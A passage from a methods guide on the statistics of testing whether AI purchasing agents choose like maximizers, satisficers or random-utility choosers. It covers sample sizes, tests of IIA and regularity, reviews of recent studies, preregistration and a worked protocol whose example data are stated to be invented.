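Suppose the agent orders d from some menu with probability p. The chance that n rollouts include no order for d is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest probability that is still plausible after n rollouts without an order, at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Rollouts with no order for d | 20 | 60 | 149 | 300 | 1,000 |
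|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible probability | 14% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |

After 20 rollouts without an order for d, the agent might still order it one time in seven.

The number of rollouts matters for the satisficing conditions, which depend on which options the agent never chooses. Suppose an agent orders a in 99.5% of rollouts and d, by mistake, in 0.5%. It has a 90% chance of never ordering d in 20 rollouts, but less than a 1% chance in 1,000. If one order is enough to classify d as acceptable, the same agent will probably look like a maximizer in a small experiment and like a satisficer with a high threshold in a large one.

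The experimenter can avoid this by setting a tolerance, such as 2%, and treating any probability below it as "never". With 300 rollouts, zero or one order for d is enough to conclude that the probability is below 2%, and 11 or more are enough to conclude that it is above 2%. A count from two to ten is not enough to conclude either.

The experimenter has to choose the tolerance before the runs. If the agent chooses d in eight of 300 rollouts, d counts as never chosen under a 5% tolerance but as sometimes chosen under a 1% tolerance. A pilot in which the agent is told to order the cheapest part can help set the tolerance. Every order for d in that pilot is a mistake, and the tolerance should be comfortably above the rate of these mistakes.

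Controlling the search order reduces the number of rollouts needed. If the harness shuffles a, b, c and d, a satisficer that finds all four acceptable will choose d in a quarter of rollouts, so it has only a 4% chance of never choosing d in 11 rollouts. If the agent sets its own search order and looks at d first in 2% of rollouts, it has a two-in-three chance of never choosing d in 20 rollouts.

### Telling two shares apart

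Most other predictions compare an offer's share on two menus. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For true shares p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts needed on each menu is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For telling 0.50 from 0.60, this formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 rollouts per menu. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives 388, so the experimenter should plan for about 390.

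| Share on one menu | Share on the other | Rollouts per menu |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 40% | 55% | 173 |
| 20% | 27.5% | 505 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to detect it. The last two rows show the earlier failure of regularity, in which b's share rose when e came into stock. The first row is for b as a single outcome, and the second is for b split into two delivery locations. The split almost triples the number of rollouts needed to detect the same behavior.

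With 20 rollouts per menu, the experimenter would detect a shift from 50% to 60% about one time in ten. An 80% chance of detection would require a shift from 50% to about 90%.

A good design can reduce the number of rollouts needed far more than a better statistical test can. For example, showing the best outcome last can separate a maximizer from a satisficer in a handful of rollouts.

### Why tasks are the unit of analysis

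Four hundred rollouts of one purchasing task measure the agent's behavior on that task precisely. But if the conclusion is about how the agent buys things in general, the sample size is the number of tasks, which here is one.

Rollouts of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.5% of them in all five attempts. It solved 15.5%, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others. Treating all the attempts as independent would greatly overstate how precisely they estimate performance on new tasks.

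It is better to run both menus on every task, calculate the change in share for each task, and treat those changes as the data. Here a means the cheapest suitable offer, whatever the product. Suppose there are K tasks with m rollouts per menu, and the true change varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ. The standard error of the average change is then

√{[τ² + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/m] / K}.

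For shares of about 50% and 60%, and a τ of 10 percentage points, this gives:

| Tasks | Rollouts per menu, per task | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 500 | 20,000 | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 50 | 4,000 | 2.2 points |

Doubling the number of tasks helps slightly more than running ten times as many rollouts on the old ones.

Researchers should test for a stable ranking on each task separately before combining the results. Suppose the agent ranks the offers a, b, c on one task, b, c, a on another, and c, a, b on a third. In the pooled data, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two times in three. The majority choices form a cycle even though the agent's choices were consistent within each task.

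### When the model changes during the experiment

A company that hosts a model can change it without notice. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested only models with downloadable weights, partly because a hosted model's weights, surrounding system and default sampling settings may all change over time.

If the experimenter runs {a, b} on Monday and {a, b, e} on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night can look like an effect of adding e. Running the menus in random order gives each menu about the same mix of the old and new versions, and if both versions follow a random utility model, so does the mix. The experimenter should also request a fixed version of the model where the company offers one, and repeat one reference menu throughout the experiment to detect drift.

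### Many comparisons and claims of no effect

With five offers, there are 140 possible tests of whether adding one offer to a menu of two or more raises an old offer's share. If additions never change the old shares, running all 140 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate will still produce about seven false alarms on average.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With a test that looks only for rises, detecting a rise from 40% to 55% takes 136 rollouts per menu if it is the only test and 394 if it is one of 140. The experimenter can reduce the number of rollouts needed by naming a few main comparisons in advance, or by running one test that covers all the menus at once.

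Many of the predictions are that nothing will change. For example, adding a $210 offer should not affect a maximizer. A non-significant result does not establish that nothing changed, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. Suppose the agent orders b in 10 of 20 rollouts both before and after the offer is added. The observed change is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 26.

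An equivalence test requires evidence that any change is negligible before the experimenter can claim "no effect". The experimenter first decides what change would be too small to matter, such as 5 points, and makes the claim only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. If the true share is 50% on both menus, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,700 rollouts per menu. If it is 98%, about 135 are enough, because shares close to 100% vary much less. Confirming that a maximizer ignores a new offer therefore takes far fewer rollouts than confirming that an evenly divided agent does.

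### Random utility as a region of possible frequencies

A single test can check a whole table of choice frequencies by treating the table as a point in space. Consider only b's share on two menus, {a, b} and {a, b, e}. An agent with one fixed ranking can produce three results:

- If b ranks below a, the shares are 0 and 0.
- If b ranks above a but below e, they are 1 and 0.
- If b ranks above both, they are 1 and 1.

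On a graph, these are the corners of a triangle. A random utility model mixes rankings in fixed proportions, so its shares are a weighted average of the corners and lie inside the triangle or on its edge. An agent that orders b in 40% of rollouts from the first menu and 55% from the second is outside the triangle. The nearest point in the triangle is 47.5% on both menus, 0.106 away.

With more options and menus, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. Each possible ranking of the options gives a corner. If the experiment covers every menu, the Block–Marschak inequalities describe the sides.

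Observed frequencies can fall outside the polytope by chance. Suppose b's true share is 47.5% on both menus, which is on the polytope's boundary. With 20 rollouts per menu, b's observed share will rise by 15 points or more about one time in five. With 200, this happens about one time in 600.

Many consistent agents lie on the boundary of the polytope, so sampling noise can put their observed shares outside it. Suppose a satisficer accepts a and b equally often and never accepts d. Adding d to {a, b} should leave both shares at 50%, but in a sample, either a's share or b's will rise unless the two menus produce exactly the same split. With 20 rollouts per menu, the splits match only one time in eight. A test that checked only whether the observed point was inside the polytope would therefore fail this consistent agent seven times in eight.

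*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2018) presents a test that allows for sampling error. The test measures how far the observed frequencies are from the polytope and checks whether chance could plausibly explain that distance. In large samples, its false-alarm rate stays near the chosen level even when the true frequencies are on the polytope's boundary.

Kitamura and Stoye designed the test for household spending. Suppose prices change between two years. A rational shopper can choose a basket in one year that would have cost less than the other year's budget, but can't do so in both years. If 60% of shoppers do this in each year, at least 20% of a fixed population must do it in both, so no mixture of rational shoppers fits. In British spending data covering five types of goods, they found that the estimated frequencies were outside the polytope, but not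 by a statistically significant distance. A check that ignored sampling error would therefore have rejected rationality.

### The tests of GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash

The November 2026 test by Chang and colleagues also allowed for sampling error, and it rejected random utility for both models. The researchers told each model that it was buying a watch for itself with its own money. The menus included every pair and triple of the 18 watches and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered each menu 2,000 times, giving 17.6 million answers per model.

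To judge the role of chance, the researchers used a bootstrap, simulating 10,000 repeats of the experiment by redrawing answers from the observed data.

| Model | Distance from the polytope | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.4 | 11.9 to 14.8 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.2 | 5.5 to 9.0 | 0.000 |

The intervals are based on how far the frequencies move across bootstrap draws, because the distance to the polytope can't change by more than that. In 95% of the draws, the frequencies moved by no more than about 1.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both models' distances from the polytope are much larger, so sampling error can't explain the rejections.

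The distances are hard to interpret because they add up small discrepancies over 8,807 menus. GPT-6 Luna's distance is equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points of share from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's is equivalent to moving about 5 points. The difference between the models is significant at the 10% level. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true distance, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 10%.

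Chang and colleagues also analyzed pilot data from a study of choice overload in people, with 25 options and 301 menus. They did not reject random utility (p = 0.14). This doesn't mean that people are more consistent than the models, because a p-value also depends on the amount of data. With random subsets of 13 options, the median p-value was 0.42, so covering more options may reveal inconsistencies that a smaller set misses.

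Five offers make only 26 menus with at least two options, so 400 rollouts per menu would take 10,400 rollouts for one task. Millions of rollouts would be too expensive for an agent that browses and fills in forms. The computation is easy because five offers have only 120 possible rankings.

### Limits on testing IIA

Testing IIA takes more rollouts than testing regularity because IIA concerns a ratio. In the earlier example, the agent split 60–40 between a and b, and 50–25–25 among a, b and c once c was available. Detecting that change in the ratio of a to b would take about 960 rollouts per menu. A quarter of the rollouts on the larger menu end in c, so they don't help estimate the ratio, and b's smaller share makes the estimate noisier.

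Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, report that Luce made a rough calculation of this kind and concluded that a test would need thousands of observations. They also prove that any test of IIA with a low worst-case error rate needs a number of observations that grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus in the experiment.

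If the experiment covers every menu of two or more options, d is 75 for five options and about 10.5 million for 20, so the lower bound grows by a factor of about 370. If it covers only pairs, the bound grows by a factor of about four. The first factor is larger because each additional menu gives the agent another way to violate IIA, and the test must be able to detect any of them. If some menus get no observations, the test does no better than guessing in the worst case, because the violation may occur only in those menus.

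This limit applies to any test, and there may be no test that reaches it. Most of the older tests estimate the chooser's preferences with and without one option and check whether the estimates agree. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which such tests often rejected IIA when it was true, even with extremely large samples, and often missed violations.

An experimenter should therefore name the menus where a violation would matter and test IIA only on those. For the purchasing agent, these might be {a, b} and the three menus that add one other offer. Passing the test on those four menus would not show that IIA holds on all 26.

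### Does PrefGraph's test allow for sampling error?

PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a study published with a software package for analyzing choices, tested GPT-4o-mini on five kinds of office decision, including alert handling, job applications and content moderation. Each had five possible actions. For each kind of decision, the study combined ten written cases with five system prompts, giving 50 configurations. In each configuration, the model chose from 15 menus, which were all ten pairs of actions and five of the triples. It answered each menu once at temperature zero and 20 times at temperature 0.7.

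At temperature zero, between 74% and 92% of configurations satisfied SARP, depending on the kind of decision. Pass rates were mostly lower for the random utility test, which used the 20 answers per menu. PrefGraph concludes that repeated sampling reveals inconsistencies that single answers miss.

Before accepting this, we need to know whether the random utility test allows for sampling error. As documented, PrefGraph appears to treat the frequencies from 20 answers as exact probabilities. The functions for repeated choices in its *API* don't take a significance level, the documentation doesn't mention a bootstrap, and the IIA check has a fixed tolerance of 0.1 regardless of the number of answers. The study also gives no p-values or confidence intervals.

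A test that treats any rise in an action's observed share after another action is added as a violation of regularity can easily fail a consistent model. Suppose the model picks one action over another 95% of the time, whether or not a third is available, and never picks the third. With 20 answers per menu, the observed split will differ between the two menus 69% of the time, and any difference means that one action's share rose when the third was added. PrefGraph found mixed answers on only 8% to 12% of menus, or one or two of the 15 menus in a typical configuration, but a single mixed menu can be enough to fail this test.

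Another version of the PrefGraph page includes SARP results for the sampled answers, apparently based on the most common choice on each menu. The table's last column gives the random utility pass rates, averaged over the five prompts in the first two rows.

| Decision | SARP, one answer | SARP, 20 answers | Random utility, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert handling | 92% | 90% | 74% |
| Job applications | 74% | 78% | 62% |
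| Content moderation, clear cases | 60% | 47% | 13% |

For alerts and job applications, sampling 20 answers barely changed the SARP result. The pass rate fell under a different test, but sampling error could account for much of that fall, so the lower rates aren't good evidence of inconsistency. The moderation row covers only 15 configurations. In severe moderation cases, the model sometimes refused to choose any of the mild actions on the menu. SARP counts these refusals as violations, but PrefGraph suggests treating them instead as a fixed limit on what the model will do.

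The study does contain stronger evidence of inconsistency. The model chose to arrange a phone screen rather than hold a job application, but chose to hold when rejection was also available. The job task produced 15 such reversals at temperature zero and 14 in the sampled answers. If the model chose the phone screen in all 20 answers from the pair and holding in all 20 from the triple, chance could not plausibly explain the reversal. A reanalysis could look for reversals this clear, and could simulate 20 answers per menu from the nearest random utility model to see how often a consistent chooser would fail the consistency test.

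The comparison between prompts is also weak because each pass rate for one prompt and one kind of decision comes from at most ten cases. Seven passes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

### One noisy ranking or a mixture of rankings

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues tested whether the choices of seven open-weight models could come from a single ranking with random noise. The models chose between pairs of jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw all 1,225 pairs in both orders with four wordings of the prompt.

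The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, this condition requires a to beat c at least as often as the larger of those two shares. For example, if a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, a must beat c at least 70% of the time. If a beats c only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

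To allow for sampling error, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate and fitted the best curve in which a larger gap between two items never makes the higher-ranked one less likely to win. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve. The shortfalls in the real data were larger than those in the simulated data for nearly every model and task, even when the researchers analyzed each prompt and order separately.

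With this much data, even a negligible violation can be statistically significant. In the separate analyses, the typical average excess was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the accident task, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Experimenters should report the size of a violation as well as its p-value.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. Such mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. However, a mixture doesn't explain every case. Gemma 4 31B violated the condition on the accident task, yet a single ranking fit its choices best. Some mixtures also look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver 41st by population among the 50 cities, while two others put it third.

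The study uses "random utility" more narrowly than economists usually do, to mean that each option has one fixed score and the model adds independent noise to the scores before comparing them. PrefGraph's *Stochastic Choice* also starts from a fixed value plus a random shock. Kitamura and Stoye instead allow any distribution of utility functions, so a mixture of rankings is a random utility model in their sense.

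In the pooled purchasing tasks, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with two-thirds of the choices. This cycle violates strong stochastic transitivity but satisfies random utility in the economists' sense, because a mixture of rankings can produce it. Two-thirds is the highest share that a mixture can give all three winners. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three results, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Three shares of 70% would add up to 2.1, which no mixture can produce.

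Chawla and colleagues reject the hypothesis that one noisy ranking explains the choices they studied. Chang and colleagues, studying different models and choices, reject every mixture of rankings. Only rejecting every mixture is evidence against a satisficer with a fixed threshold and one search distribution, because such an agent also behaves like a mixture of rankings.

### What success rates leave out

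Reliability scores for agents also come from repeated rollouts, but they record only whether each rollout succeeded. Two common scores are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

These scores can rank agents very differently from a test of their preferences. Suppose three agents each choose one offer from each of the menus {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. The maximizer always buys the cheaper offer. The satisficer finds all three offers acceptable and reads each menu in random order, so it buys the first one it reads. The cyclic agent buys a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. The table gives each agent's pass^5, averaged over the three menus.

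| Agent | Success means any suitable part | Success means the cheapest part |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficer | 100% | 3% |
| Cyclic agent | 100% | 67% |

If any suitable part counts as a success, the score can't distinguish the agents. If only the cheapest part counts, the cyclic agent looks much more reliable than the satisficer, even though the satisficer follows a stable rule and the cyclic agent has no consistent ranking. That score may suit a company that wants the lowest price every time, but it is little help in understanding how the agents choose. Recording the outcome class of every rollout takes almost no extra work and lets anyone calculate a success rate later, whereas choice frequencies can't be recovered from a record of successes alone.

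## Registering the test and reaching a verdict: a worked protocol

A full record of outcomes lets other people recalculate a result, but it doesn't show what else the experimenter tried and discarded. Suppose the purchasing agent buys the cheapest part in 95% of rollouts under one prompt and in 40% under another. An experimenter who reports only the first prompt can call the agent a maximizer, and nobody who checks the published data will find an error. Pre-registration guards against this by requiring the experimenter to publish a dated record of the hypotheses, materials, outcome definitions and decision rules before collecting any data.

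### Why cheap experiments need registration

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that preregistration should become standard for agent experiments. In a study of people, every extra version needs new participants, so cost limits how many versions a researcher tries. An AI benchmark is cheap to rerun, but everyone uses the same questions and scoring. An agent experiment is cheap to rerun and has dozens of adjustable parts, such as the prompt, model, tools, memory settings and retry rules. If each version has a 5% chance of a false positive, a researcher who tries ten independent versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

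Vaccaro showed how much these choices can matter by testing language models for anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency of a number someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Some of the spread is probably noise, but a researcher looking for a particular result could select from noisy results just as easily.

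In Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and every prompt word for word. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and state how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. They also separate hypothesis tests from exploratory analyses. If they plan to compare several prompts or models, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They may base decisions on early results, such as switching to harder items when accuracy exceeds 90%, if they write the rule first. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during the pilot, confirm that they haven't begun collecting the real data, and commit to what they will share.

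### Objections and replies

When a rerun takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, a researcher can easily try many versions of a test and report only one. Vaccaro gives this as a reason to register tests, though some researchers think such quick, cheap reruns make registration pointless. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because others can repeat only the version that the researcher chose to publish.

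Registration might also slow down exploration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The skeptic, Socart, says that many good studies begin with curiosity about a model and no hypothesis. Socart also worries that supervisors may steer students away from open-ended questions if registered work looks more trustworthy, and that the paperwork will tend to grow. The defender, Zeny, answers that exploratory work needn't be registered and that researchers can revise their plans. Vaccaro adds that a surprising result gains credibility if the researcher reports it as a surprise and confirms it in a registered follow-up. This reply is fairly strong for agent experiments, since the follow-up also takes little effort to run.

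A company may retire the model before anyone can repeat the study. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of them, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that every study of a proprietary model include at least one open model, which researchers can keep. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) treats its archived measurements as the reference for its own numbers, and its code as the reference for repeating the study on newer models.

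A model can also change or disappear during the runs. Rajput and colleagues set their program to abort if the server returned any version of Jev except the one they requested. Their account ran out of credit about three-quarters of the way through, which paused the runs for six hours. They had shuffled the calls from all their experiments together, so the pause affected every condition alike. If a company withdraws the model, the experimenter should restart on a successor and report the two sets of results separately.

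The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can prove the experimenter didn't run the test before registering it. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates with two hypotheses about soldiers' injuries. He looks at the soldiers, sees that only one hypothesis fits, and registers that one. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilots, though a dishonest researcher can still lie.

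Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger safeguard, in which a researcher registers the study and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive daily food diaries had fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as a "hack" if it moved the answer at least three percentage points in the desired direction.

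Between 73% and 74% of the hacks in each task failed on the next model. The researchers also registered their own experiment, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. In the diary task, roughly 24% of all usable combinations counted as hacks, and 27% of hacks carried over, so a hack found on the current model was only slightly more likely to work on the next than a usable combination picked at random. With only 100 diaries per run, many of the hacks may have been chance results.

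This method works well when the model is a measuring instrument. A preference test is about a particular agent, so running it on the next model would measure a different agent's preferences. The experimenter can hold back tasks instead. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether praise in a tool's description makes an agent more likely to choose it. Wang held back three of 14 types of task, picked with a recorded random seed, and ran them once after locking the analysis. Four kinds of praise together raised GPT-5.4-nano's choice of the praised tool by 44 points on the other tasks and by 35 on the held-back ones. A hypothesis about the separate kinds of praise passed on the other tasks but failed on the held-back set, which was smaller and so more likely to miss a real effect. For the purchasing agent, the experimenter could register 50 product categories and use a later public lottery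 draw to choose among them.

*Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, warns that careful registered studies may still produce conflicting findings, because results often depend on minor details of the design. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of variants together with a rule for combining them. With the purchasing agent, that could mean running the same test under three instructions and reaching a separate verdict for each.

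### What to freeze

The table lists what a test of maximizing and satisficing has to fix before the first rollout that counts.

| Item | What the experimenter records |
|---|---|
| Sorting function | The program that assigns outcome classes, and its results on hand-built final states |
| Menus | The offers in stock in each condition, and a script that reaches each one |
| Search orders | The sequence of offers in each condition, and how many the agent sees at a time |
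| Prompts | The exact instructions, tool descriptions and error messages |
| Model version | The full version name, settings and harness, and what happens if the version changes |
| Number of runs | Valid rollouts per condition, and whether extra runs are allowed |
| Tolerance | The share of rollouts that may depart from a prediction |
| Refusals | Counted as "no action" and kept in the total |
| Crashes | Replaced only if the infrastructure log shows a fault |
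| Refutation | The result that would refute each hypothesis, as a number |

The last row is easy to forget. Wang's original plan had no decision rule for two of the hypotheses, and Wang added one in an amendment before collecting the main data. Under this rule, a hypothesis counted as supported only if the four kinds of praise had a significant effect when combined and at least two of them had a significant effect separately. One hypothesis was that praise leads agents to pick tools that can't do the job. For GPT-5.4-nano, the combined praise raised such choices by 13 points, but fewer than two kinds had a significant effect separately, so the verdict on the main tasks was "not supported". If Wang had written the rule after seeing the data, Wang could easily have reached the opposite verdict. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) avoided this problem by stating its decision rule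 as algebra before any of the models it would apply to existed.

The registration can be short. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that it should contain only what helps readers tell planned analyses from later ones. The experimenter can attach the prompts and code as files, or publish a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) used hashes to freeze its system, data, scoring program and hypotheses before producing any model output on a test, then ran the test once.

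A hash is useful only if readers can trust its date. Wang kept the plan in the project's own repository, where the researcher controls the record, so a public registry would have provided stronger evidence. A registry can also make it harder to file many plans and report only the successful one. Data Colada describes checks that flag very similar registrations and link those filed within days of each other.

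### The registered test

Suppose an experimenter registers a test in which the agent has to order one suitable part. The agent opens offers one at a time, each costing the company $2 to open, and earlier offers stay available. In the prompt, the experimenter states the fee and tells the agent that every price between $100 and $200 is equally likely. The agent remembers nothing between rollouts, so it can't learn that the same five prices keep appearing.

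There are four hypotheses about how the agent chooses. A strict maximizer seeks the lowest purchase price and ignores the fees. A satisficer takes the first offer at $130 or less. A maximizer with search costs minimizes the price plus the fees. Under the stopping rule derived earlier, it accepts $120 or less when each offer costs $2 to open, and $140 or less when each costs $8. Under the fourth hypothesis, the agent takes the first item it sees.

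As before, the prices are $100 for a, $110 for b, $125 for c, $180 for d and $200 for e. Each prediction specifies what the agent buys and how many offers it opens.

| Condition | Order shown | Fee | Strict maximizer | Satisficer | Maximizer with search costs | Takes the first item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best offer last | c, b, a | $2 | a after 3 | c after 1 | b after 2 | c after 1 |
| Unacceptable offer first | e, c, b, a | $2 | a after 4 | c after 2 | b after 3 | e after 1 |
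| Best offer removed | c, b, d | $2 | b after 3 | c after 1 | b after 2 | c after 1 |
| Search cost raised | c, b, a | $8 | a after 3 | c after 1 | c after 1 | c after 1 |

The second condition alone separates these four agents. The other conditions identify the imitators from the earlier tests of search order. An agent that buys the cheaper of the first two offers is ruled out as a satisficer because it buys b in the first condition, and one that always takes the last item is ruled out as a strict maximizer because it buys d when a is removed. Raising the fee distinguishes a satisficer with a $115 threshold, which still buys b, from the maximizer with search costs, which switches to c.

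The rules fail to catch one imitator, a satisficer with a very strict threshold. If it accepts only prices below $110, it matches the strict maximizer in all four conditions, so the experimenter has to register that verdict as "strict maximizer, or a satisficer with a threshold below $110". A fifth condition that starts with a price just above $100 would separate the two. A good way to find such gaps is to run the rules on scripted agents before registering, as *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* did with its measure of stopping.

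The experimenter plans 200 valid rollouts per condition, in shuffled order, with no extra runs. A rollout matches a prediction if the agent buys the predicted offer after opening the predicted number of offers. In a pilot, the agent made mistakes in 3% of rollouts, so the experimenter sets a more generous tolerance of 10%.

| Matching rollouts out of 200 | Result for the condition |
|---|---|
| 189 to 200 | Pass |
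| 171 to 188 | Unclear |
| 0 to 170 | Fail |

The 95% confidence interval for the true share lies entirely above 90% with 189 matches and entirely below 90% with 170. A hypothesis is supported if it passes all four conditions, refuted if it fails any of them, and otherwise undecided. At most one of the four hypotheses can be supported, because each predicts a different result in the second condition.

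### From results to verdicts

All the data in this table are invented. Each cell gives an agent's most common result and how many of the 200 rollouts ended that way.

| Agent | Best offer last | Unacceptable offer first | Best offer removed | Search cost raised | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a after 3: 197 | a after 4: 195 | b after 3: 196 | a after 3: 194 | Strict maximizer, or satisficer below $110 |
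| 2 | c after 1: 198 | c after 2: 193 | c after 1: 197 | c after 1: 199 | Satisficer |
| 3 | b after 2: 192 | b after 3: 190 | b after 2: 194 | c after 1: 191 | Maximizer with search costs |
| 4 | c after 1: 200 | e after 1: 198 | c after 1: 199 | c after 1: 200 | Takes the first item |
| 5 | c after 1: 196 | c after 2: 181 | c after 1: 195 | c after 1: 197 | Undecided |
| 6 | b after 2: 195 | c after 2: 194 | b after 2: 196 | b after 2: 193 | None of the four |

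Agent 1 passes as a strict maximizer in every condition, with at least 194 matches in each. The other three hypotheses fail in the first condition, where at most three rollouts could match any of them.

Agents 2 and 4 give the same result in three of the four conditions. They differ only on the $200 offer, which agent 2 skips and agent 4 buys. Without that condition, the satisficer and first-item hypotheses would both have passed for each agent.

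Agent 3 switches from b to c at the higher fee, which rules out a satisficer with a $115 threshold. The agent has 190 matches in the second condition and passes by a single rollout. The experimenter should report this narrow margin, but it doesn't change the verdict.

Agent 5 is the ambiguous case. The first condition refutes the strict maximizer and the maximizer with search costs, and the second refutes the agent that takes the first item. The satisficer passes three conditions, but in the second it matches only 181 of 200 rollouts, or 90.5%. The confidence interval is about 86% to 94%, so the agent's true rate of departure from satisficing could be above or below the tolerance. In the other 19 rollouts, the agent bought e immediately 12 times, bought b after opening three offers three times, and ordered nothing four times.

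Ruling out every other hypothesis does not show that agent 5 is a satisficer, because the agent may follow a procedure that nobody registered, such as satisficing in most rollouts and taking the first item in the rest. The experimenter also cannot drop the 12 orders for e as slips, because the registered rule allows replacements only for infrastructure faults, and these were purchases. Dropping them would leave 181 matches out of 188, or 96%, and the satisficer hypothesis would pass. Adding rollouts until the count reached a passing level would be no better, because the experimenter would be choosing when to stop based on the result.

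The verdict is therefore "undecided". The experimenter can register a new, larger test of the second condition. If the agent's true matching rate is 93%, about 700 rollouts would give an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 90%.

Agent 6's results clearly refute all four hypotheses, so its verdict is not "undecided." The results fit an agent that always opens two offers and buys the cheaper one, but the experimenter noticed this only after seeing the data, so this finding is exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that registration should allow researchers to reclassify work in this way. A new registered test could use different orders and check whether the agent still opens exactly two offers.

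The final report should include the predictions that failed. *Knowing the Store* (2026) does this by listing each frozen file with its date and outcome. It doesn't present some of its later additions as confirmatory because, although they were registered before their runs, earlier results on the same items were already known.

### Checklist for a finished study

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE-LLM*, provide a general checklist for reporting studies that use language models. It covers the exact model version, settings, number of runs, prompts, memory and any filtering of outputs. For a test of maximizing and satisficing, a reviewer should also ask:

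1. Did an independent registry date the plan before the first rollout that counts, and did the experimenter disclose the pilots?
2. Does the frozen sorting function give the reported classes when someone else runs it on the saved final states?
3. Do the results include every registered menu, search order, prompt and model?
4. Do the valid rollouts, refusals and crashes add up to the number of rollouts started?
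5. Did the same model version and harness run every condition, with no memory carried between rollouts?
6. Could each hypothesis have failed, and does at least one condition separate each pair of them?
7. Did the experimenter apply the registered cutoffs, even when the verdict was "undecided"?
8. Did the experimenter date and explain every change to the plan, and label later analyses as exploratory?
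9. Does the conclusion apply only to the agent, instruction and kinds of task that the experimenter tested?
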